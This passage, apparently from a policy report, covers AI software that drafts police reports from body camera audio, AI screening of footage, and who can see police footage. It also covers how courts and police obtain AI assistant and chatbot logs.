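The participants had only read about the incident, so they were more like prosecutors or supervisors than an officer who was there. Errors might mislead an officer less, because the officer remembers the event, or more, if stress left gaps in that memory for the errors to fill. A sensible rule would have the officer give a statement from memory, then watch the video and add a second statement, and would have the department keep both. The officer could still correct mistakes, and investigators would see what changed.

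### From audio to a signed report

A police report is often the only official account of an incident. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, notes that it affects pretrial detention, plea bargaining and trial strategy. Since 2024, departments have been trying software that drafts the narrative part of the report from camera recordings. The best-studied product is Draft One, from the camera maker Axon, and it works roughly like this:

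1. Software turns the sound from the officer's camera into a transcript.
2. The officer enters a few basic facts, such as the type of crime and whether there was an arrest.
3. The system sends the transcript and those facts to a large language model, with Axon's instructions on how to write a report. The model produces a draft.
4. The draft includes prompts for things the sound can't supply, such as what a suspect looked like. The officer has to fill in or delete each one.
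5. The officer edits the text, confirms that it is accurate and copies it into the department's records system. A supervisor then reviews it like any other report.

Draft One works only from audio, so its drafts omit anything that happened silently unless the officer adds it. For this reason, the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, trained officers to describe their actions and observations aloud while recording. That probably improves the drafts, but it also changes the evidence. If an officer says "he's reaching for something," the transcript includes that claim whether or not it was true, and the model may state it as fact in the narrative. Some newer products, such as Code Four, also use the video.

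### Does the software save time?

Axon promoted Draft One with a quote from an officer whose department spent 82% less time on reports. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested the claim in Manchester. They randomly gave the software to 42 of 85 patrol officers and compared 755 reports. The software made no significant difference to the time between opening a report and submitting it.

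The planned analysis estimated that the software saved 30 minutes per report, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 107 minutes saved to 48 minutes lost. Durations varied about eleven times as much as the researchers had expected when they chose their sample size, probably because a few reports sat open for a very long time.

The follow-up checks are more informative. Among reports finished within four hours, officers without the software took about 51 minutes and those with it took 2 minutes longer, with an interval from about 6 minutes faster to 10 minutes slower. These checks weren't part of the original plan and could miss savings on the long reports they left out, but they would have detected an 82% saving.

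People have offered different explanations. The R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026) says that officers used the time they saved to check the draft. Matthew Barter, a Manchester police lieutenant who worked on the study, told reporters that it was "just easier to type the report themselves", according to Techdirt. Both accounts are plausible, but the trial recorded only when reports were opened and submitted, so it can't show how officers spent the time in between. Adams and colleagues also point out that much of a report is data entry about people and property, which the software didn't do.

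Departments' own figures look much better. In Fort Collins, Colorado, reports took 8 minutes with Draft One and 23 without, according to KQED. But the comparison wasn't randomized, and officers may have used the software mainly for simple incidents. Anchorage police, by contrast, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial because reviewing drafts reduced the time savings, according to the EFF, a digital rights group.

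A sheriff's office in Summit County, Utah, also stopped after its trial. It had used an optional setting that puts obvious errors into each draft and makes the officer fix them before continuing. Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) reports that the office thought this setting was necessary, but that it made the time savings less impressive. In nearby Heber City, where an officer said that a report that would usually take an hour had taken eight minutes, the setting was off and the police chief hadn't heard of it. Two departments are limited evidence, but some of the time saved may come from officers spending less time checking the drafts.

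The Manchester trial used GPT-4, a 2023 model far behind current ones. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes and produce drafts that need less editing, so a new trial could find that they save time.

### Errors, and who catches them

The best-known error comes from Utah in December 2025. A Heber City police sergeant told a local television station that a draft report described an officer turning into a frog. The software had treated dialogue from *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background, as part of the incident, according to FOX 13's *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*. The story spread nationally after Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026).

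The details are less certain than the headlines suggest. In late October, before the department's own trial began, Heber City's police chief told the city council about a frog report, according to the Park Record. In that version, the report came from West Jordan police and the film was something like *Harry Potter*. There may have been two such reports, or one story may have changed in the retelling.

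A believable error in an AI-written report is more dangerous than an absurd one, such as the claim that an officer was a frog. If a character on television had said "I've got a gun", the draft might have attributed the line to the suspect, and a tired officer with nine more reports to finish could have missed the mistake.

Departments rely on supervisors to catch what officers miss. In 2026, Adams and colleagues tested this by having 92 experienced reviewers, all sergeants or above, rate reports without being told which ones involved AI. The reviewers gave 354 ratings of 80 reports from a randomized trial, 20 of them AI-assisted. They could identify the AI-assisted reports no better than chance. They rated those reports lower on accuracy (p = 0.038) but found no overall difference in quality, and they approved about 22% of each kind.

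In an ACLU post, Adams says the drop in accuracy would move an average report to about the 36th percentile. That is meaningful if it's real, but the evidence is thin. It comes from only 20 AI-assisted reports, and reviewers scored several qualities besides accuracy, which made it more likely that at least one would differ by chance. The reviewers also scored how accurate a report seemed rather than counting its errors against the video.

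Reviewers rated the AI-assisted reports less accurate and less complete, but approved them just as often. The lower completeness ratings are what you would expect from software that works only from sound. The ACLU takes some comfort from the finding that experienced police managers "are not" fooled by AI-written reports, but the approval rates suggest otherwise.

### Rules on drafts and disclosure

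If reviewers can't recognize AI-assisted reports, someone has to tell them. Since May 2025, the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 180* (2025) has required a disclaimer on any report written wholly or partly with generative AI. The report's author must also certify that they have checked it for accuracy.

*California SB 524* (AGORA) goes further by requiring the report to name each AI program used and the officer to sign that the facts are true. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a log of who used the software and which footage it drew on. The research organization CNA (2026) calls this a targeted approach, in contrast to Colorado's broader limits on police AI.

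Keeping the first draft is the most useful of these requirements. A defense lawyer can compare it with the final report to see what the officer changed, and an officer who never changes anything will stand out. Draft One didn't keep its original drafts when Heber City tried it. California's rule requires the department to identify the footage behind a report, but doesn't itself require keeping that footage as long as the report. If the department deletes the video first, a reader can see that the officer changed a sentence but can't check which version was right.

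Where no law requires police to disclose that AI helped write a report, disclosure depends on a software setting. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, and Fort Collins turned off the notices that their software added by default, according to an investigation cited by The Good Men Project. A 2026 bill from the Utah Legislature proposed requiring departments to publish how they use certain AI settings. Prosecutors in King County, which includes Seattle, refuse all AI-assisted reports. That protects the officer's testimony, but it would also exclude AI software even if it proved more accurate than a rushed officer.

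### Screening footage nobody watches

Software can also review the large majority of recordings, which no supervisor has time to open. It transcribes the audio, and in some products analyzes the images, then labels events or scores the conversation. A person then watches what it flags. Spokane County in Washington State recently received almost $1 million from the US Justice Department for a system that will mark arrests, pursuits and uses of force. Supervisors will be able to search for a phrase like "step out of the vehicle" and jump to that moment.

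Finding an arrest in a recording is much easier than judging whether it was justified. *Artificial intelligence in police research* compared AI measures of police encounters with those of trained human observers. Each of the five AI measures matched at least one of the observers' measures to some degree, but several things the observers recorded were unrelated to anything the AI measured. The AI measures still supported the original study's conclusion about the program it evaluated. Software may therefore be good enough to compare groups of officers before it is good enough to judge one officer's conduct.

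Misconduct is also rare, so most flags can be false, as with face recognition and watchlists.

In a hypothetical example, a department screens 10,000 recordings, 50 of which contain misconduct. Its software flags 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No misconduct | about 498 | about 9,452 | 9,950 |
| Total | about 543 | about 9,457 | 10,000 |

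Only about one flag in twelve is correct, so a department that disciplined officers based on flags alone would mostly punish people who had done nothing wrong.

The software is still an excellent way to choose which recordings to watch. If supervisors picked 543 recordings at random, they would expect fewer than three to show misconduct. Among the 543 that the software flags, they would expect 45. Cutting false alarms would help them more than catching the last few cases. If the false alarm rate fell from 5% to 1%, the share of flags that are correct would rise from 8% to nearly a third. Perfect detection with the false alarm rate still at 5% would raise it only to 9%.

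The 90% figure is hard to verify. The five missed recordings are among about 9,457 that the software passed, so a reviewer would have to watch roughly 1,900 to find one. A department could instead test the software on recordings where an investigation has already confirmed misconduct, but those are probably the more obvious cases. The software also can't flag an encounter that the officer didn't record.

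Supervisors also have to keep looking carefully after eleven false alarms in a row. São Paulo's experience suggests that review depends at least as much on whether commanders want it done.

### When an assistant keeps only the summary

An officer who was present has to check and sign an AI-drafted police report, but the owner of an AI assistant may never read most of what it writes. The assistant could record a line from a television drama as something a friend said over dinner, and the mistake could stay in the log for a year.

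Guillaume Delepine, who runs a company that makes AI for searching evidence, tells police departments, "Don't bring the chatbot to court", according to Axios. He wants them to use it to find the relevant moment in the recording and bring that instead. They couldn't do this if an assistant had deleted the sound. An employer who screened staff logs for insults would get false alarms, as police departments do, but couldn't replay the conversations to check which flags were right.

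Some measurements show how much a summary loses. Zheng and colleagues, whose tests on simulated conversations favored keeping the full text, asked each memory system thousands of questions about a week-long log and a year-long log. The table gives the share of open questions each system answered correctly, as a range across the two AI models used.

| What the system keeps | Week-long log | Year-long log |
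|---|---|---|
| Full text | 34–36% | 38–46% |
| Full text with added tags and links | 32–38% | 37–50% |
| Summaries, about 62% of the original length | 20–33% | 26–40% |
| Short extracted facts, about 35% of the original length | 12–13% | 11–20% |

Even the best system got half of the questions wrong, and results depended heavily on the type of question. On the year-long log, the systems that kept the full text correctly answered 73% to 79% of questions about a specific detail of one event, but only 20% to 38% of questions that combined several events and 22% to 37% of questions about when something happened. An assistant might therefore be fairly good at recalling what a landlord said about the boiler, but poor at working out how many times the landlord promised to fix it, or when.

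These figures understate what is possible now. One of the two models, GPT-4o-mini, was a small model from 2024, and today's best models would very likely do better with the same text. On the year-long log, the summaries trailed the plain full text by 12 percentage points with the older model and by 6 with the newer one. But a better model can't recover a sentence that an earlier summary left out.

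In another respect, the figures overstate performance on real recordings, because the test conversations were clean text, with no mumbling, crosstalk or television. The scoring also counts a missing answer and a false one as equally bad, though a confident false answer is much worse in a dispute.

An owner's memory of the conversation may not be much of a check either. In Spearing and colleagues' experiment, people who read a false report within a day or so of learning the true version absorbed some of the report's errors. Someone who reads their assistant's summaries every evening could absorb errors the same way and then sincerely confirm them. In the columnist's dispute over a hotel drink, the summary matched the columnist's memory. That match is good evidence if the columnist recalled the conversation before opening the app, and much weaker evidence otherwise.

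Makers could reduce these problems without keeping all audio indefinitely. An assistant could keep the audio for a few days, so that the owner or the other person could check a disputed remark while both still remembered it. It could also keep the first transcript unchanged beside any later summary or edit, as California requires of police drafts, and link each claim in a summary to the words it is based on. Deleting the audio at once is probably still better for the people recorded in most small talk, but when the owner may later use a conversation against someone, a summary that nobody can check is a greater risk to that person than stored audio.

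## Who can see police footage

A recording can settle a dispute only if the people involved can get a copy. With police footage, the department normally decides whether they do, even when its own officer is the one accused. How much anyone else can get depends mostly on their role. In the United States, the usual position is roughly this:

| Who wants the footage | What they can usually get | Common obstacles |
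|---|---|---|
| The officer | Their own recordings, often before writing a report | Few |
| Prosecutors | Footage for the cases they handle | Missing or mislabeled video |
| Defense lawyers | Footage that prosecutors must share before trial, and more if a judge orders it | Late or incomplete delivery |
| Oversight bodies | Whatever their legal powers let them demand | Departments that refuse or delay |
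| The person filmed | A copy in some states, otherwise the same as the public | Deletion before they ask |
| A bereaved family | Sometimes a private viewing, otherwise a records request or a lawsuit | Open investigations |
| Journalists and the public | A redacted copy, if no exemption applies | Exemptions, fees and delay |

The Marshall Project (2023), summarizing an investigation by ProPublica and The New York Times, reports that departments have withheld footage even from the agencies that investigate police misconduct. These agencies ought to be able to get footage much more easily than journalists can.

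### From request to release

A reporter or relative who has no special right to a video can file a public-records request. Police department staff then find the video and decide whether an exemption lets them withhold it. The federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), for example, lets agencies withhold law enforcement records if releasing them could interfere with a case or unjustifiably invade someone's privacy. If the department decides to release the video, staff redact it first, and the requester may have to pay for the staff's time.

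ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, tested this process on the 101 killings by US police in June 2022. Video existed for 79 of them. More than a year later, the authorities or the families had released it for only 33. Reporters requested the other 46 videos, with these results:

- In 26 cases, the agency refused or never replied.
- In 14 cases, it offered the footage for a fee, from $19 in one Georgia county to nearly $16,000 in one Florida county.
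- In six cases, it eventually handed over the footage for free.

A high fee may reflect the work involved rather than an attempt to discourage requests. Redacting video of a short traffic stop can take hours, and a dozen officers may have filmed the same shooting. But few families can easily pay $16,000, so for them a quote that high has much the same effect as a refusal.

State laws differ widely in what footage people can request. The Illinois body camera law exempts most footage from public-records requests, but generally not footage of an arrest, a use of force, an injury or a death, or footage that has drawn a complaint. The person filmed can also request the recording. South Carolina was one of the first states to require cameras, but it exempts all footage from public-records requests. People who appear in a video and defendants who need it can still request it, and the department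 may release other footage if it chooses. A journalist asking about a shooting therefore has a legal claim to the footage in Illinois, while in South Carolina the department decides whether to release it.

A right to see footage is also useless once the department has deleted it. Illinois departments must keep recordings for 90 days and then destroy them, unless someone has flagged the encounter for a reason such as a complaint or a use of force. They must keep flagged recordings for at least two years. Deleting the rest protects the many people in uneventful videos, but someone who takes four months to decide to complain may find that the recording is gone.

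Storing video for longer costs more, which is hardest on small departments. When Nebraska began requiring departments to keep video for at least 90 days, the police in the town of Wahoo dropped their cameras, according to The Appeal. The program would have cost the five-officer force $15,000 a year. A rule meant to preserve evidence can therefore leave a town with no recordings.

### Deadlines for releasing footage

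Some cities avoid arguing over each request by setting a deadline for releasing footage. In Chicago, a police watchdog agency routinely releases video of shootings and other serious uses of force within 60 days, according to *ICE will release body camera video only when seen in the agency's 'best interests'* (Foley, 2026). Philadelphia's police very rarely release video of specific incidents and have no policy on when to do so.

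Madison, Wisconsin, may adopt a much shorter deadline than Chicago's. Police1's *Wis. city officials iron out bodycam implementation after fatal OIS* (2026) reports that the city's police promised to buy body cameras after an officer fatally shot Corey Ruiz, and that the proposed rules would require footage of police shootings to be released within 15 days.

Investigators can reasonably ask for 60 days, because they may not have interviewed every witness after two weeks, but so can a family waiting to learn how a relative died reasonably ask for 15. Either deadline differs more from Philadelphia's approach than from the other, because a fixed date applies to embarrassing videos as well as flattering ones. Both deadlines cover only the most serious incidents, so someone whom an officer insulted or searched unlawfully would still have to file a request.

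### The US immigration agency's "best interests" rule

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests people for deportation, has written its own interests into its policy on releasing body camera footage. The policy became much more important in 2026, when ICE hurried to equip all its field officers with cameras. Its officers had shot and killed two people in July, and no body camera recorded either shooting.

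The directive from ICE (2025) sets out what happens when a camera records a serious injury or a death in custody:

1. The agency's internal affairs office convenes a review group of senior ICE officials and ICE lawyers.
2. The deputy director consults the group and recommends whether a quick public release is "in the best interest of the agency".
3. If the answer is yes, ICE's privacy office redacts the video. It must hide officers' faces, name tags and badge numbers.
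4. The press office confirms that the release won't interfere with an investigation or lawsuit, and that the officers in the video know about it.

The whole process should generally take no more than 72 hours. But if the director finds "specific and compelling circumstances" that redaction can't resolve, ICE can withhold the video or delay its release indefinitely.

Nobody from outside ICE sits in the review group. Before releasing video, ICE must notify federal prosecutors and the officers shown in it, but it doesn't have to notify the injured person or the family of someone who died.

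The previous directive, ICE (2023), made quick release the default and had no "best interests" test. Officials needed a reason to withhold such a video, whereas now they need a reason to publish it. The change is smaller than it may sound, because the review group already had to decide whether footage met the standard in an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump has since rescinded, and the director could already withhold video indefinitely.

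In a statement reported by the Associated Press (2026), ICE's acting director, David Venturella, objected to press coverage of the rule. Venturella said that the policy protects investigations and privacy, matches those of other federal agencies and complies with FOIA, and that reporters had confused the quick release of footage after an injury or death with ICE's broader power to release it.

The test applies only to quick release, and people can still request footage under FOIA or sue for it. But both are slow, and the public often makes up its mind about a killing within days, when the agency's statement may be the only account available. The ACLU calls the rule "exactly the opposite" of one that would make cameras useful for oversight. That seems right for the cases the rule covers, since an agency's interests are most likely to conflict with the public's after its officers have seriously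 hurt someone.

ICE's rules on keeping footage are much stricter than its rules on sharing it. The agency must keep every recording until the National Archives approves a deletion schedule, and must log who watches each one. Under the looser sharing rules, a family may wait indefinitely for video of a shooting, even after the officer who fired has watched it. Officers can watch their own footage before giving a formal statement about a use of force, although their reports must disclose that they did.

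### Does release favor the custodian?

Policymakers who rushed to buy cameras after 2014 often failed to decide who would control the footage, Crime and Justice News notes in *Are Police Body Cameras Failing To Provide Transparency And Accountability?* Police departments kept control by default. According to the R Street Institute, critics soon accused departments of publishing videos that supported the official story and withholding incriminating ones.

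This could happen without anyone intending to deceive. A video of an officer pulling a child from a river needs little discussion before it goes online, while a video of a questionable shooting goes to lawyers, who find reasons to delay its release.

Suppose a department has videos of 100 serious uses of force, 20 of which look bad for the officer. It publishes 60% of the videos that look fine (48) and 20% of those that look bad (4). Only 8% of the 52 published videos look bad, compared with 20% of the full set. The public gets a misleading picture even though the department released more than half of the videos.

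ProPublica's figures can't settle whether this happens in practice. They show that departments withheld most videos of killings, but not that the withheld videos were worse. Better evidence comes from footage that the agency under scrutiny didn't choose to release:

- In October 2025 a Border Patrol agent shot Marimar Martinez, a Chicago teacher, five times. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs both the Border Patrol and ICE, said that she had "ambushed" a patrol vehicle. She survived. Prosecutors released the body camera video four months later, after a judge said that the government had shown "zero concern" for her reputation, according to The Vibes' *Video release challenges U.S. account of Chicago border patrol shooting* (2026). An ABC News analysis by Looft, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Video suggests DHS exaggerated claims about the shooting of Marimar Martinez*, compared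 the footage with the department's account of ramming and ten cars boxing agents in, and found signs of exaggeration.
- In September 2025 an ICE officer killed Silverio Villegas-Gonzalez in a Chicago suburb. The department said that he had hit an officer with his car and dragged him "a significant distance". Footage from the local police cast further doubt on that account, according to Raw Story's *'DHS lied'*.
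- In December 2026 a federal judge in Philadelphia ordered ICE to free a Mexican man who had lived in Pennsylvania for more than two decades. The agency's own footage had undercut its story of his arrest, as Raw Story's *ICE story blown apart by bodycams* (2026) reports.

These cases show that an agency's inaccurate account can go uncorrected until someone outside the agency gets the video. They don't show how often this happens, because journalists have much less reason to write about footage that confirms what an agency said.

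New York's police have withheld some footage of their own officers and released other footage quickly. When ProPublica asked why they withheld footage, the department cited its commitment to privacy but didn't say which policies required withholding it. On October 8, 2026, ICE officers in Manhattan shot Oscar Belgal in the neck while his five-year-old son was in the car. New York's police released their own footage the next day, according to *NYPD rushed man shot by ICE to hospital in police SUV* (Feuerherd, 2026). It showed city officers deciding not to wait for an ambulance and driving Belgal to a hospital themselves. It didn't show the shooting, and *NYPD Releases ICE Shooting Bodycam Footage* (Wang, 2026) describes growing calls for ICE to release its own video.

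Police in Austin, Texas, were almost as quick in September, when they shared video two days after an ICE shooting there (Bitonel, 2026, *Austin ICE shooting*). Departments can evidently release footage within days when another agency is under scrutiny. These are only two cases, and footage of a shooting's aftermath may raise fewer legal problems than footage of the shooting itself, but they suggest that redaction and review do not always take months.

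A department can also choose which parts of a video to release. Phoenix police publish edited videos of violent encounters, often without critical details, and don't routinely release the uncut footage with them, according to Cronkite News. Police chiefs tend to like edited videos with narration. In a poll described in Popular Science's *A new poll reveals split opinions*, only about one in five members of the public preferred them, while between a quarter and a third wanted the raw video immediately.

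The evidence makes it likely that released footage favors the agency holding it, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. Researchers could try to measure this in a city that adopts a release deadline like Chicago's, by comparing the videos police chose to publish before the rule with those it requires them to publish.

White House border czar Tom Homan told CBS News in July that body cameras exonerate agents more often than they provide evidence of wrongdoing. If he is right, ICE would gain from releasing all its footage on a fixed schedule, because people would have more reason to believe the videos that clear its officers.

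### When a court asks for the video

A judge can order the police to produce footage, but cases in São Paulo show that such an order can fail without anyone openly refusing it. In *“Body cams” e os operadores do direito*, Toledo, Jesus Filho and colleagues (2025) searched criminal cases from 2022 at the city's main criminal courthouse and found 75 in which someone had raised the question of body camera footage. The courthouse receives about 66,000 cases a year, so this was rare, although the keyword search may have missed some cases and many officers had no camera.

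Judges made 35% of the requests, the defense 33% and prosecutors 7%. Some judges may have been passing on a request from one side, but the records often didn't show this. Nobody asked for footage at a custody hearing, where a judge sees a newly arrested person and can ask about mistreatment. Lawyers wanted the video later, mostly to challenge an officer's testimony.

Police responses varied widely. In one drug case, the judge had to ask three times and then threatened to report the delay to the force's internal affairs office. In another, the police sent information about different officers and an unrelated case. When they didn't supply a video, they generally said only that they couldn't locate it, which left the lawyers with nothing to pursue.

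Some of this was probably disorganization. There was no standard procedure for most of 2022, so judges wrote to internal affairs, battalions or police stations. In incidents with many officers, the police report didn't always list everyone present, and a lawyer can't request video from a camera they don't know about. But São Paulo's public defenders were still running into obstacles in most of the cases they analyzed from late 2024.

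Judges sometimes denied requests themselves. Toledo and colleagues describe one such case, in which the judge found it hard to believe that officers wearing cameras would frame an innocent man, partly because the defense could have asked for the recordings and exposed the lie. That reasoning treats wearing a camera as proof of honesty even if nobody watches the video, so a dishonest officer would be better off with a camera than without one.

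When courts did get footage, it helped some defendants win acquittals, but some judges disregarded it. The sample is too small to estimate how often footage changes the outcome.

### Good reasons to withhold footage

Police cameras film people who are injured, undressed, grieving or terrified, often in their own homes. Once the video is online, nobody can reliably remove it. Blurring a face doesn't help much if the neighbors recognize the front door. This privacy risk is a strong reason not to publish most police footage, and a good reason to make some requesters wait.

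The privacy at stake belongs to the person filmed, so a department can't convincingly cite it as a reason to refuse that person's request for the video, or their family's request if they died. The department can still blur bystanders. Illinois law handles part of this well by requiring written permission from any victim or witness who had a reasonable expectation of privacy before the department releases the footage to the public.

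Departments also argue that publicity could influence jurors or damage an investigation. International Business Times' *Body Camera Footage Not Released In 40 Percent Of Fatal Police Shootings* notes that there is little evidence for this. Concern about witnesses is still reasonable, since watching a video can change what they remember. But that concern is less persuasive when it comes from an agency that lets the officer under investigation watch the video before giving a statement.

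Agencies can also easily cite an open investigation as a reason to withhold footage. Techdirt's *ICE Says It Will Fit Every Officer With A Body Cam* (2026) points out that ICE can investigate every shooting and withhold the footage until it has finished. Customs and Border Protection, which includes the Border Patrol, gave this reason for withholding its footage of the killing of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026. Its commissioner told Congress in February that the video would come out "when it's appropriate", but it hadn't come out by August.

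A law could let a department withhold footage for a fixed period, such as 30 days, to protect an investigation, and then require it to persuade a judge that a particular interview or test still needs secrecy. Texas has gone much further in the department's favor. It requires all relevant investigations to finish before footage becomes public, according to International Business Times, so a slow investigation also delays the footage.

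### Taking the decision away from the police

*Body-Worn Camera Footage Retention and Release* (Sogade, 2022), a law review note, describes American laws and agency policies as moving toward more openness and proposes an intermediate framework for public access. ICE's change in 2025 shows how easily an agency can reverse its own policy. The 2023 directive stated that ICE could rescind it at any time without notice and that it gave nobody an enforceable right.

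A legal right to see the footage, held by the person filmed or their next of kin, would be harder to reverse. It would also avoid much of the privacy problem, because a family could watch a video without it being made public. The right would need a retention period long enough for people to use it, and a limit on fees. It wouldn't help the public learn about a pattern of misconduct if families preferred to keep their videos private, or if a city required them to do so as a condition of settling their lawsuits.

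Independent custody goes further by giving someone other than the police the power to release footage. Chicago has part of this, since its watchdog publishes the videos. Most American departments already store footage on an outside company's servers, but that isn't independent custody because the company works for the department. An independent custodian would need its own copy of each video from the moment of upload, the authority to release it without the department's consent, and access to the record of who had opened or changed the file.

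Independent custody of footage has drawbacks. More people could watch strangers at their worst moments, and the city would have to pay for staff and security. A mayor who appoints the custodian could choose a friendly one. The custodian also couldn't release video that an officer never recorded. Still, the case for independent custody seems strong for deaths and serious injuries, because the department has so much at stake and there are few enough incidents for a small office to handle.

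AI assistant logs have no obvious independent custodian. The owner could choose to share only the flattering parts of a log, and the company that runs the service has no relationship with the other person in the conversation. A public office that kept everyone's private conversations in case of a dispute would be so intrusive that it would be far worse than the problem it was meant to solve.

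## Who can obtain an AI assistant's logs

Someone who wants body camera footage can usually request it only from a police department. An AI assistant's log can be spread across the owner's device, the owner's account and several companies' servers, so someone who wants it can ask more than one party.

Most people who have demanded AI records in court so far wanted typed conversations with chatbots. One case below involved a smart speaker, and none involved a device that recorded all day. The cases show which legal routes exist, but they reveal much less about how courts would treat the words of bystanders.

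### Where the log is and how long it lasts

A single request can leave data in several places. In an example from Liu and colleagues, someone wearing the VisionClaw glasses holds up a product and asks the assistant to check its reviews and price, then add it to an Amazon cart if both look good. The phone app builds a transcript, Amazon records the item in the cart, and the request may also leave data with Google and on the computer that runs the agent. Clearing the phone app doesn't necessarily delete the data held elsewhere.

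Commercial products differ in which records they keep and for how long. Under its 2025 voice policy, Meta could keep recordings and transcripts of spoken requests to its glasses for up to a year, or up to 90 days if it recognized an accidental activation. OpenAI's policy that year was to keep a ChatGPT conversation until the user deleted it, then erase it within 30 days. Bee users can delete their transcripts and summaries whenever they like.

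Even a device that waits for a trigger phrase can keep what other people say. *Through the looking glass*, a guide by British barristers at Doughty Street Chambers, notes that Meta's policy covers mistaken activations and background sound. The policy also lets trained reviewers and outside companies handle recordings in some circumstances.

These periods are only defaults. A court can order a company to keep records for longer, including records that users have tried to delete.

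### Police searches

Police can look for a log on a suspect's device or demand it from a company. They tried both in Bentonville, Arkansas, where James Bates said he had woken up in November 2015 to find his friend Victor Collins dead in his hot tub. Prosecutors charged Bates with murder. Officers had found an Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker, in his kitchen and hoped it had recorded something incriminating.

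The police served Amazon with a warrant for any recordings and transcripts from a 48-hour period, according to EFF. Amazon handed over Bates's account details and purchase history but refused to provide the recordings and transcripts. With a second warrant, the police extracted data from the Echo and from one of his phones, but another was encrypted. When the state said it would enforce the first warrant, Amazon asked the court to throw it out. Amazon argued that the First Amendment protects both what people ask a voice assistant and what they hear back, so the police should have to show a compelling need for the recordings and a close link to the investigation.

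No judge ruled on that argument, because Bates agreed to release the recordings before the hearing in March 2017. Prosecutors later dropped the case. The prosecutor cited new information from the defense and a fresh look at the evidence, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Charges dropped in hot tub death*, so it isn't clear that the recordings mattered.

The police wanted ambient sound, but ABA Journal's *Can Amazon's Alexa provide murder clues* explains that an Echo sends audio to Amazon's servers after someone says its wake word, so this one had probably captured little of the night. A Bee left on in the same kitchen could have produced a transcript of the whole evening. Amazon's argument also seems weaker for such a transcript, because it concerned requests to a machine, not conversation between friends.

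Investigators have since used typed chats in cases of arson, fraud, vandalism and child exploitation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). In one vandalism case, the suspect gave officers a passcode and permission to search a phone. The officers found that the suspect had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields.

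People's protection is less certain when the police go to the company instead. The Fourth Amendment restricts unreasonable searches, but under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose its protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. The Supreme Court has limited that doctrine for phone location data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it protected 127 days of cell tower records, partly because people can hardly live without phones and phones create those records automatically. On June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it also protected location history held by Google, even though the police had demanded only a short period, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026).

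Neither ruling covers chats or transcripts. *Chatrie* strengthens the case for protecting them, since people's conversations are usually more private than their locations. But nobody needs a Bee to take part in modern life, and its owner chose to send the audio to a company. Police may already be getting warrants for these records, because the Stored Communications Act requires one for some content held by communications and cloud companies.

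People recorded by an assistant have less protection than its owner. American courts have long held that someone who confides in another person takes the risk that the listener will tell the police. A guest also usually can't challenge a search of the host's account, so the police could use the host's log against a guest who never agreed to be recorded.

Police can use AI logs to find a suspect they can't name. The Congressional Research Service describes a September 2025 warrant that may be the first federal warrant of this kind for a chatbot. Investigators in a child exploitation case knew only a username, but the suspect had told an undercover investigator about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The warrant ordered OpenAI to identify the user who had entered that prompt.

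That prompt was unusual enough to point to one person. A demand to identify every assistant owner whose transcripts contain a certain name or threat would also identify people who had only discussed a news story, or stood near someone who did. *Chatrie* involved a similar search, a warrant for data about phones near a crime scene. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court geofence ruling expands constitutional privacy protection for electronic records* notes that the court left open whether such a warrant is specific enough.

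### The New York Times and 20 million chats

The largest known demand for AI logs came from newspapers. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build their AI systems, and other publishers followed. They want logs of ChatGPT conversations, which are not ambient recordings, to show how often the chatbot reproduced their work.

In May 2025 a New York federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had chosen to erase, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. The court ended the continuing duty that autumn, after several months in which deleting a chat had not erased it as users expected.

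The two sides then fought over how many conversations OpenAI had to hand over. The Times first demanded 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to produce a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI had proposed searching the sample itself and producing only conversations that involved the publishers. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order and rejected the company's privacy objection, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March, Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs that predate its filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

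OpenAI removed identifying details from the sample and limited what the publishers could copy. The sample left out deleted chats, temporary chats and enterprise customers' chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. Users whose chats were included had them handed over in a dispute they had nothing to do with.

Removing identities from an always-on log would be much harder than removing them from typed chats. A typed question about a rash may reveal little about who asked it, but four people talking over dinner might mention a child's school, an employer and a recent operation. Anyone who knew the family could recognize them from the transcript, even with the names removed. A judge who followed the OpenAI rulings might still order a sample, but the privacy objection would be much stronger.

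### Lawsuits between private people

Someone who sues an assistant's owner can usually ask the owner directly for relevant logs, because each side in an American civil case must produce relevant material it controls. A growing number of Americans have had private chatbot conversations made public in court, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026).

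Talking to an AI about a legal problem may not be as protected as talking to a lawyer. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected a defendant's exchanges with the public version of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for legal advice, and the work-product doctrine covers material prepared for a lawsuit.

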